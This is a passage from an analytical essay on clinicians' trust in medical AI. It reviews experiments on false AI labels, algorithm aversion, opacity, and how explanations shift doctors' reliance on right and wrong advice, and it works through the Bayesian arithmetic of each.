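Clinicians also get feedback on only some cases, and the system's advice often determines which ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 routine films, the program marks 9 of the 10 films with nodules and 99 of the others. If the hospital sends every marked patient for a CT scan and sends the rest home, the doctor hears about the 9 nodules found and the 99 false alarms, but not about the nodule the program missed.

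Now suppose the program finds only half the nodules. It marks 5 of the 10 films with nodules, along with the same 99 clean ones, and the doctor again hears about many false alarms and no misses. The only difference is that she learns of 5 nodules instead of 9, which she could easily attribute to a healthier group of patients. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this verification bias. Because of it, a clinician in daily practice can learn a good deal about how often a program raises false alarms, but hardly anything about what it overlooks.

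Treatment can make it even harder to tell whether an alert was right. If a sepsis alert goes off, the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, then either the alert saved him or he never had sepsis. The doctor doesn't see what would have happened without the antibiotics, so one who likes the system will tend to favor the first explanation, and one who is tired of alerts will tend to favor the second.

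A clinician who has no independent way to check the correct answer may judge the AI against her own. In the thousand invented cases of the previous section, the AI was right 90% of the time but agreed with the clinician's first answer only 78% of the time. If she assumes that she was right whenever they differed, she will estimate its accuracy at 78%, wrongly counting as successes the 40 cases in which both were wrong.

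### False labels on sixty patients

Immediate and complete feedback on each decision would remove many of these difficulties. Even with such feedback, most physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) failed to discover that an AI's classification of patients was false.

Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians through an online survey platform and asked them to imagine treating a rare illness with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, in random order. An "AI" label described 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug, meaning likely to respond to it, and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

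Recovery rates did not depend on the labels. In Experiment 1, which had valid answers from 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The drug therefore raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the correct rating was 50 for each group. In Experiment 2, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless and the correct rating was 0.

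| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments, treating one group much more often than the other, and afterwards believed the drug worked better in the group they had treated more. In Experiment 2, they also believed the drug worked, although it did nothing. Outside the laboratory, the error in Experiment 1 would keep a good drug from people who need it. The average physician in that experiment left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, so six or seven fewer recovered.

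The physicians' own choices help to explain why they didn't notice that the labels were wrong. At the average treatment rates in Experiment 1, a physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 19 of the 30 recovered. She gave it to about 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, and about 14 of the 30 recovered. If she compared these totals, the labels looked correct, but the first group recovered more often only because she had treated more of its members. Comparing only the patients who got the drug would have shown her the error, because 70% of them recovered in both groups.

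Selective treatment also makes it harder to judge how well a drug works, because physicians need to know how patients fare without it. In Experiment 1, each physician had only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group. The average rating for this group was 69.5, very close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, so many physicians may have just reported how often treated patients got better. In the other group, where each had about 13 untreated patients for comparison, the average rating of 51 was almost exactly right.

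The ratings fit this explanation in part. In Experiment 1, physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients rated the drug higher for that group (a correlation of 0.40), while the correlation for the "highly sensitive" group was weak and could have been due to chance. In Experiment 2, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.23, respectively. Vinas and colleagues note that their design can't prove treating more patients caused the higher ratings. A physician who had come to believe in the drug would also have given it more often.

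It is less clear that physicians in Experiment 1 should have rejected the labels. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would make the observed recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points or more for about a third of physicians. A physician who initially believed the labels would seldom have seen enough evidence to reject them, just as 20 cases are too few to distinguish a 95% program from a 90% one.

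The physicians' ratings in Experiment 2 are harder to excuse. The average physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover anyway. By chance, the drug would have looked somewhat useful to some physicians, and because the scale had no negative values, the average rating would have been slightly above zero even if everyone had reasoned perfectly. But that effect is far too small to explain ratings of 47 and 68. People often believe a treatment caused a recovery when both are common. Psychologists call this an illusion of causality, and the physicians seem to have had it too.

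Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians with a better opinion of AI to follow the labels more closely. In Experiment 1, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their rating of this particular AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug or how much they distinguished between the groups. With 105 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the result for favourable attitudes was fairly close to the usual threshold of significance. Still, a hospital might learn little about which doctors were likely to follow bad labels by surveying their opinions of AI. The physicians rated the AI's reliability after the last of the 60 patients, and the average was 3.65 out of 5, so they still considered the worthless classification more reliable than not.

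Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this applies to real medicine. The physicians' professions were self-reported. The physicians had no patient histories, no knowledge of the disease and only two options, whereas a doctor at work could notice that a "less sensitive" patient had done well on a similar drug before. The instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI, so many participants probably assumed that someone had. It is often sensible to defer to an established classification when one knows nothing else, and medical training encourages this. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate such deference from bias, but they argue that deference doesn't explain the mistaken ratings of the drug.

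The experiments also don't show that the label worked because it came from an AI, since no group of physicians saw the same labels from another source. In an earlier version with members of the public, Vinas and colleagues didn't present the classification as an AI's and got similar results. Labels from any source may have this effect, but an AI that sorts every patient in a hospital would extend it to far more people.

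### When clinicians see the system fail

The physicians in these experiments never saw the AI make an obvious error. The label "less sensitive" only expresses a probability, so a patient who recovers after receiving it doesn't contradict it. People can react very differently to an error they can see.

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore make errors, were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Their loss of trust was excessive, because it led them to choose the worse forecaster.

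These participants weren't clinicians deciding about patients. The nearest test here is the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, who told nurses and physicians after every case whether the AI had been right. The first four recommendations were correct and the next two wrong. In one of the two series of cases, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 on a 7-point scale over the first four cases, then dropped to 3.56 at the fifth. Participants rated each recommendation before they learned whether it was correct, so this drop can't have been a response to feedback about an error. The wrong recommendation probably looked less plausible, or the case was harder.

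The later results are more informative, but mixed. In the same series, trust declined by a little over one point across the 21 cases, after adjusting for whether each recommendation was right. In the other series it didn't decline, although the AI made just as many errors. The reason is unclear, because the cases differed and only the second group had a time limit.

Participants' decisions show little sign that they gave up on the system. The 17th recommendation was correct in both series, and 25 of 34 participants accepted it in one series and 28 of 34 in the other, although everyone had seen at least seven wrong recommendations by then. Because the AI was wrong more than half the time, some loss of trust was justified, and the participants who kept accepting its bad advice arguably still trusted it too much.

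The experiment doesn't prove that clinicians are immune to algorithm aversion. Everyone in it saw the AI fail, so it had no comparison group of similar clinicians who hadn't, and no one saw a human adviser make the same mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues also cite experiments outside medicine in which trust was hard to rebuild after a system had performed badly, and sometimes fell even as the system became more reliable.

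Clinicians may also forgive some errors more easily than others. Three of the radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed would tolerate some false alarms if they could check them quickly and the system caught things a human might miss. A common example was pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, where a false alarm requires a second look but a miss can kill. That is a sensible way to weigh errors they know about, but radiologists see every false alarm and may never hear about a missed clot. A program that misses clots may therefore lose less of their trust than one that raises too many false alarms.

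## Why machine advice can seem objective, and what opacity adds

Clinicians who seldom hear about a program's misses have to judge it partly by other things, including the fact that it is a machine. Because a program doesn't get tired on a night shift or cling to a favourite diagnosis, its advice can seem more objective than a colleague's.

### How the inference runs, and where it fails

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar describes a mental shortcut he calls the machine heuristic. People who use it assume that machines are more objective and accurate than humans because machines follow rules and have no feelings or interests of their own.

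Numbers can strengthen the impression of objectivity. If a sepsis program displays a risk of 37.2%, the figure looks rather like a temperature of 37.2 °C, which doctors don't usually question. Opacity, meaning that a user cannot see or understand how a system reached its output, may strengthen the impression further. A doctor who can't examine the reasoning has to rely on what she believes about the source, and if she believes that machines are impartial, she has a reason to accept the advice. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a paper on AI and clinical care in Africa, warns that health workers may come to treat algorithmic advice as superior because of its authority, whatever its quality.

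Consistency gives clinicians some reason to see machine advice as objective. An X-ray program can give a film the same reading at noon and at four in the morning, which most doctors can't promise to do. But a program can also repeat, with perfect consistency, choices that people made when they built it.

Some of those choices concern the data. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of an AI for diagnosing melanoma that is hard to use on patients with darker skin because its image collection included few of them. Other choices concern the labels, which are the answers a model learns from. The paper also describes an algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to represent how much care they needed. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. The error came from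 its makers' choice of what to predict, not from prejudice in the algorithm itself.

Labels can be a problem in X-ray reading too. A biopsy is the best evidence of what a lung nodule is, but not every patient has a biopsy. Experienced doctors therefore label the training images by eye, and their standards differ. Suppose the doctors who labelled the images for the emergency department's program tended to overlook nodules behind the heart. The program would learn to leave those nodules unmarked, and a test scored against the same doctors' labels would count the program's misses as correct answers.

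Someone also has to choose the threshold for drawing a box. Suppose the program gave the man in the opening example a 7% chance of having a nodule, but draws a box only at 10% or more. The absence of a box then partly reflects a decision about how many false alarms doctors will put up with. With a threshold of 5%, the program would have drawn a box on his film, and on the films of many healthy people.

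A risk score describes a group to which a program has assigned the patient, so it isn't a measurement in the way a temperature is. Suppose 20 of 100 patients will develop sepsis. One program gives all 100 a risk of 20%. Another divides them into two groups of 50, and gives 30% to a group in which 15 people develop sepsis and 10% to a group in which 5 do. Both programs' figures match what happens, yet the same patient can have a risk of 20% on one screen and 30% on the other. The second program is more useful because it separates the patients better, but its figures still describe groups, even if they are given to a decimal place.

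### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell distinguishes three causes of opacity, and Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, applies her classification to clinical decision support. The first is secrecy, where a company or state deliberately hides how a system works. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, reports that intellectual property clauses limit the sharing of the source code and architecture of screening AI. The second is lack of technical knowledge, where the information is available but the user can't read it. The third is complexity, where even the designers can't understand the system. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, say that if someone stopped such an algorithm in the middle of a run, no human could explain its state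 or predict what it would do next.

A system can be opaque for only one of these reasons. A secret sepsis score might be a simple sum of six laboratory values, which any doctor could follow if the company published it. But publishing every number inside a deep neural network would help neither the emergency doctor nor most engineers. Zhang and Zhang think regulation can reduce secrecy and education can reduce ignorance, but they regard complexity as inherent in machine learning.

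The three kinds of opacity look identical on a busy shift, because in each case the doctor sees only a box or no box. The difference matters when a hospital decides what to demand from a supplier. Even if a network is too complex for anyone to understand how it gets from a film to a box, the company can disclose which patients supplied the training films, who labelled them and where it set the threshold. This is the information a clinician most needs to correct an exaggerated belief in the machine's impartiality.

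Opacity also need not raise trust. If a doctor falls back on her opinion of the source, her trust depends on that opinion, and some people think machines are rigid and overlook what is particular to each patient. Experiments can test whether clinicians lean towards the flattering stereotype of machines or the unflattering one.

### The same advice under two labels

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this directly by giving clinicians identical advice and changing only its stated source. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all of the suggestions, and each participant got six right ones and two wrong ones. Some participants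 read that the advice came from an AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from AI. The less specialised physicians' ratings did not clearly differ by label. Neither group showed the preference for machines that the machine heuristic predicts.

The label also had no clear effect on the final diagnoses, but the quality of the advice had a very large one. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and other physicians' was about 38 points higher. The radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not visibly protect them when its advice was bad. Two of the films with large gaps in accuracy showed disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to miss things. The missed nodule in the emergency department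 was in one of these places. Because no participant read the films without advice, the experiment can't show how many of the errors they would have made on their own.

Gaube and colleagues call physicians susceptible if they made a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, which was true of 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the less specialised physicians. Each participant saw only two films with wrong advice. Among the less specialised physicians, 41% misdiagnosed one of these films and 17% misdiagnosed neither, so the group misdiagnosed about 62% of them. If each physician had had the same chance of error on each film, about 39% would have misdiagnosed both, which is close to the observed 42%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that some physicians are much more gullible than others.

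A follow-up points slightly the other way. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians only correct advice and analysed 222 participants' answers on six films. Some of the advice came with a mark on the film showing where the problem was. For unmarked films, labelling the advice as coming from an "AI" rather than a "radiologist" roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 2.10). The published coefficients imply that a newly qualified non-specialist would get a typical unmarked film right 85% of the time with the "radiologist" label and 92% of the time with the "AI" label. With a mark, the figures are 93% and 94%.

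This pattern is at most a hint that people rely on the source of advice when they can't see its basis. Chance could easily explain the difference between marked and unmarked films (p = 0.14), and the label had no clear effect on accuracy in either group of physicians taken separately.

The paper's abstract states that physicians rated AI advice more highly than human advice, but its results don't support this. On a seven-point scale, non-specialists rated advice labeled as AI 0.04 points lower than advice labeled as human, and radiologists rated it 0.02 points higher. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Radiologists did report about a third of a point more confidence in their own diagnoses when the advice carried the AI label. This extra confidence was harmless here because all of the advice was correct.

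### A dipstick and an AI of equal accuracy

A doctor often has to weigh an AI against a familiar test rather than against a colleague. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, studied this with 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's clinics. They read descriptions of six invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a positive or negative result and answered again.

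Huang and colleagues gave some physicians a result from a urine dipstick, which changes colour when white blood cells are present, and gave the others a result from a hypothetical AI that used the patient's records and a dipstick result to predict what a laboratory culture would show. They gave both the same accuracy (80% sensitivity and 60% specificity) and asked physicians to assume that the AI had clinical approval.

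The dipstick moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI moved them by about 10.9, or 41% less. Much of the gap came from physicians who hardly used the AI. Among physicians who saw the AI's output, 34% changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick.

Bayes' rule shows how far they should have moved. The odds of infection after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the result's likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the result occurs in infected patients than in uninfected ones:

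positive result: 0.80 / (1 − 0.60) = 2

negative result: (1 − 0.80) / 0.60 = 1/3

A negative result is therefore the stronger evidence, since it divides the odds by three while a positive one only doubles them. For a patient who starts at 50%, the average responses that Huang and colleagues estimated work out as follows:

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
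| Physicians shown the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians shown the AI | 65% | 35% |

With the dipstick, the physicians came very close to the right answer. With the AI, they shifted their estimates about 15 points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally strong. Even those who used the AI gave too little weight to its negative results, but they responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick. Huang and colleagues suggest that this reflects training, because Danish doctors learn that a negative white-cell test is good for ruling infection out but have no such rule for a new AI, and reading the same two accuracy figures evidently didn't give them one.

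The error affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians with the AI were 15 percentage points less likely than those with the dipstick to drop a plan to prescribe antibiotics. Positive results led to about the same number of new prescriptions in both groups.

Overlap between the AI's evidence and the physicians' own is unlikely to explain why they discounted its advice. The AI used patients' records, and the case descriptions already gave some of the same information, such as existing illnesses and current drugs. A careful doctor should discount evidence she has already counted, but the second part of the experiment showed that the physicians were bad at this.

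In that part, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, always in agreement. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing. Others learned that the AI hadn't used it, so the two counted as separate evidence. The difference can be large. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of infection, and the positive likelihood ratio is 3 for the AI and 2 for the dipstick. Two positive results raise the chance to 43% if the AI has already used the dipstick, and to 60% if the results are independent.

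The physicians responded to the dipstick by nearly the same amount whether it was redundant or additional evidence, so they overreacted to positive results in the first case and underreacted in the second. Physicians who had earlier seen a positive AI result alone wrote almost twice as many prescriptions for similar patients when a redundant positive dipstick was shown beside it. Showing doctors the inputs to a score can thus lead them to count the same evidence twice. More than three-quarters of physicians wanted to see the dipstick separately, though fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI.

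In their comments, physicians who used the AI tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on, while those who ignored it more often mentioned a general distrust of the tool or the lack of transparency in how it worked. Age, sex and familiarity with generative AI made no clear difference to whether physicians used the tool, but those at clinics that held more email and video consultations were more likely to use it. These findings come from a survey about an imaginary product, and doctors who used a real one for a year might learn how it tends to perform, as they had with the dipstick.

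### Which clinicians trust the machine

The claim that people trust advice more when it comes from a machine holds up poorly for specialists judging work in their own field. Radiologists rated the "AI" advice lower, and Danish physicians discounted an AI that competed with a test they knew. Hildt describes a trial in Copenhagen in which an AI listened to emergency calls and flagged cardiac arrests without giving reasons. The AI missed fewer arrests than the dispatchers, but they did not recognise significantly more with its help and seem to have neglected its alerts. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict and undervalue statistical methods, which is nearly the opposite of the machine heuristic.

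The claim is more plausible for clinicians who lack the expertise to judge the advice, have no familiar test to compare it with and can't see what it is based on. A surgeon who asks an AI about a patient's heart medication may be one example. But there is little evidence for the claim even among these clinicians. The less specialised physicians in the 2021 experiment showed no preference for the AI label, and the follow-up provides only the hint from unmarked films.

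A more general danger is that clinicians follow wrong advice regardless of its apparent source. In the 2021 experiment, physicians who received wrong advice from a supposed colleague did about as badly as those who received it from a supposed AI. A hospital that addressed only deference to machines would miss most of that problem.

### Whether tested reliability can replace understanding

The Danish physicians who complained about transparency had been told how accurate the tool was. Philosophers disagree about whether that should have been enough.

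Those who think careful testing can be enough to justify using an opaque program point out that doctors have always used treatments they don't understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations can also mislead doctors. For many years surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than an explanation of how it works, and choosing a less accurate program because it is more transparent can harm patients for the sake of reassuring doctors.

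Durán and Jongsma give this position a theory, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not she can follow the process. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- checks of the program against known solutions and real data
- tests of whether its results survive changes in the model's assumptions
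- a record of past successes and failures
- the judgment of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency moves the problem without solving it. Suppose a second program produces a heat map to show which parts of an X-ray influenced the first. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the map is faithful, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first. This is a good argument against treating an explanation as proof, but a weaker argument that explanations are useless, since a doctor could test the maps for reliability just as she could test the original program. Durán and Jongsma seem to accept something like this, because they end by proposing transparency as a further indicator of reliability.

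Their conclusion is also limited, because a justified belief in a result doesn't settle what to do about it. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, two doctors who both want to keep the baby safe may still act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, and the other may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

The case against opaque programs relies on disagreements between doctor and machine. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and a program classifies it as melanoma. Grote and Berens, whose argument *The Deception of Certainty* takes up, treat this as a dispute between two apparent experts and ask how much weight the doctor should give the machine. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask what he saw, and his answer might show her a detail she had missed or reveal that he was looking at the wrong mole. An opaque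 program doesn't explain its classification, so she has little basis for deciding whether to defer to it or ignore it in this particular case.

A reliabilist can reply that the AI's track record gives her a basis. In the thousand invented cases used earlier to compare measures of reliance, the AI was right in 160 of the 220 disagreements, so a doctor would be right in 73% of them if she always deferred and 27% if she never did. But to do better than the AI, she has to pick out the 60 disagreements in which she was right, and reasons are one of the few things that could help her.

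Defenders of opaque systems sometimes argue that human experts are black boxes too, since a radiologist can't fully explain how she recognises a tumour. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* replies that a colleague has examined this patient and knows what question the doctor is asking, while an algorithm's published accuracy was measured on a test population. An algorithm can also make the same error across a whole group of patients in every hospital that runs it, whereas a clinician's colleagues mostly don't share her errors.

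The point about populations is weaker than it seems, because a dipstick's sensitivity also describes a test population, and doctors use dipsticks on individuals every day. Systematic errors are a more serious worry. A large enough test can find them and the maker can correct them everywhere, which is an advantage over scattered human mistakes, but it is hard to know which group to test. A neural network studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Its prediction matched the records because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care. Using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Someone with only an accuracy figure would have to think of testing for the odd treatment of asthma, which someone who could read the model might notice at once.

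A further, practical objection is that accurate results help patients only if doctors act on them properly, and the Danish physicians didn't. If they kept discounting negative AI results at the same rate, a negative result would need a likelihood ratio of about 1/7 to move them as far as a ratio of 1/3 should. A less accurate tool that they understood might therefore lead to better treatment. The reliabilist's best answer is that doctors seem to use the dipstick well because they learned a rule for it, and they could learn one for the AI.

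Some of the dispute is about what it means to give a system authority. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a planned AI for monitoring babies' heart rates during labour. The interviewees were willing to use it if it was accurate and improved outcomes, but they expected to make the decision and bear the responsibility themselves. Dlugatch and colleagues conclude that clinicians want to trust that such a tool works, without trusting it as they might trust a person. They would rely on it but keep the authority to judge when it applies.

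This is a reasonable description of how a doctor uses a dipstick, which gives her one finding to weigh with others. The description is harder to maintain when an AI has already weighed the findings and delivers a diagnosis, because the diagnosis is what the doctor herself has to decide. None of the 13 had used the system, and Dlugatch and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' attitudes may change once they use these tools.

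These clinicians cared little whether a university or a company had built the tool, unlike most of the radiologists interviewed in Amsterdam and Zurich. They wanted to know how its makers had tested it, on which women, and with what margin of error, so they could judge the evidence themselves. A midwife sees too few cases to establish a program's accuracy quickly on her own, so she depends on seeing other people's tests. A maker could show her those tests even if nobody understood how the network works, so if she can't see them, it is because the maker has kept them secret.

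## What explanations do to trust

A doctor can learn from published tests how often a program errs, but not whether it has erred about the patient in front of her. The program's reasons might help her judge that. If a program reports that a baby is in distress because the heart rate falls after each contraction, a midwife can check the trace for those falls.

Explainable AI systems give some explanation for their output. The hope is that clinicians will follow advice that comes with good reasons and override advice that comes with bad ones.

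Explanations can help a doctor judge whether an AI's answer is right only if they are less convincing, on average, when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 73% of cases, and a doctor finds its explanation convincing in 90% of the cases where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. If she is convinced, the chance that the answer is right rises to 80%, and if she isn't, it falls to 40%. But if she finds 90% of the explanations convincing in both groups, the chance stays at 73% whether she is convinced or not. She then learns nothing from the explanation about whether the answer is right, although she may well feel surer of it.

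Human colleagues tend to hesitate and hedge when they are unsure, often without meaning to. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models don't show uncertainty in this way. An LLM can explain a diagnosis of heart attack just as fluently when the patient actually has pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can look similar on an ECG.

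### Heat maps, feature lists and written reasons

GradCAM, a common method of making heat maps, estimates how strongly each region of an image influenced a neural network's output and colours the image accordingly. If the map highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray, the radiologist has good reason to ignore the result. Most errors are harder to spot from the map. A program that misclassifies the shadow of a rib as a tumour will probably highlight the rib, much as it would highlight a real tumour. The map shows which region influenced the result, but the radiologist still has to decide what is there.

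A feature list shows how much each item in a patient's record raised or lowered the program's score. For a sepsis score, it might show that a fast pulse added six points and a normal temperature subtracted two. SHAP, one popular method, takes the difference between this patient's score and the average score and divides it among the items in the record. Another, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for patients similar to this one. These numbers describe how the program calculated its score, so they can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which such lists gave users more to think about without helping them detect errors.

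Explanations written by an LLM are the easiest to read, but they may have little to do with how a system reached its answer. In one experiment on skin disease, a neural network classified photographs, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote an explanation for whatever classification the network produced. Such explanations can be medically sound without describing how the network reached its classification.

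Explanations can raise trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave written reasons and marked the relevant regions of the image. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model.

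AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. An ordinary AI model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with image-based explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be systematically biased against groups of patients, which probably contributed to their errors.

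Later studies had mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. They write in the abstract that explanations increased trust, but they counted four studies in which trust rose, three in which it fell and three in which it didn't change. Some of the decreases were desirable, because clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing that its reasons for a wrong answer were poor.

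### An experiment with 257 medical students

Khanna and colleagues measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice, with 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan. Each student read 15 short cases and chose one of five drugs for each, for a total of 3,855 decisions across all students. The advice came from GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly. The students had scored 61.7% without help on a separate set of ten questions.

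For each case, students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then predicted how much more certain the AI's advice would make them, saw the advice, and divided the points again. To encourage honest reporting, students were paid more the closer their probabilities were to the truth. Half the students received an explanation with the advice. It typically went through the patient's history and laboratory values, compared them with recommended targets, and argued for a drug.

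Accuracy here means the probability a student gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice. When the AI was right, explanations raised it by 6.3 points, and when the AI was wrong, they lowered it by 4.9. The effect depended heavily on what the student had thought beforehand:

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
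| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations helped most when students were wrong and did most harm when they were right. They made hardly any difference when the student and the AI already agreed on the correct drug. Wrong advice was damaging even without an explanation. In the second row, students who had started with the right drug gave it only 35.7% after unexplained advice, even though they had committed to an answer first.

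Because the AI was right 73% of the time, the gains outweighed the losses:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points.

If the two effects stayed the same with a different AI, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. Almost any system a hospital would consider buying should be more accurate than that. But this calculation gives equal weight to abandoning a wrong drug and abandoning a right one, and the two may not matter equally to a patient.

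Explanations also made students more certain when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by adding up the squares of each student's five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for a student with no idea and 1 for one who is certain. After wrong advice, the average was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one. For a student choosing between two drugs, that is like going from 91% to 94% sure of the one she prefers, and a doctor that certain is unlikely to look anything up.

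Some students saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points for these students and by 3.1 for the others. Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating probabilities makes explanations more harmful. The evidence for this is thin, since the difference of 3.5 points is about the size of its standard error (roughly 3.2). Students who saw probabilities with an explanation also did better on wrong advice than those who saw a single explained recommendation, giving the correct drug 11.6% of the time rather than 7.3%, presumably because some of them saw it listed as the AI's second choice. They did a little worse than that group when the AI was right.

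### Working out trust from a change of mind

Khanna and colleagues didn't have to ask students how much they trusted the AI, because they could work it out from how far each student's probabilities moved. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a recommended drug is correct after the advice. If p is the student's probability for that drug beforehand and μ is the AI's accuracy, and if a wrong AI is equally likely to pick any of the four other drugs, the new probability is

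pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4].

Researchers normally put in μ to find out what someone should believe. Khanna and colleagues put in what the student did believe and solved for μ. The result is the accuracy the AI would need for her change of mind to be correct. Suppose she gives a drug 30%, the AI recommends it, and she goes up to 85%. She has behaved as if the AI were 77% accurate. (The paper uses the same example and prints about 85%, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

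The students' average implied accuracies were as follows. The true figure was 73%.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| With explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

For example, in a case with only two possible diagnoses, a doctor might think the correct one is 70% likely while an AI favours the other. If the AI is 73% accurate, she should multiply her odds of 70 to 30 by 27/73, which lowers her belief in the correct diagnosis to 46%. If she treats the AI as 79.2% accurate, she multiplies by 20.8/79.2 instead, and her belief falls to 38%, eight points lower. With the 75.8% that students gave unexplained wrong advice, it would fall to 43%, so the explanation accounts for about five of those eight points.

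This doctor should change her mind in any case, because the AI's accuracy is higher than her confidence in her diagnosis. An explanation can change the decision of a colleague who starts out 77% confident. After she sees the AI's answer, her confidence should fall to 55%, so she should keep her diagnosis. If she treats the AI as 75.8% accurate, her confidence falls to 52% and she still keeps it. If she treats it as 79.2% accurate, her confidence falls to 47% and she gives up a correct diagnosis.

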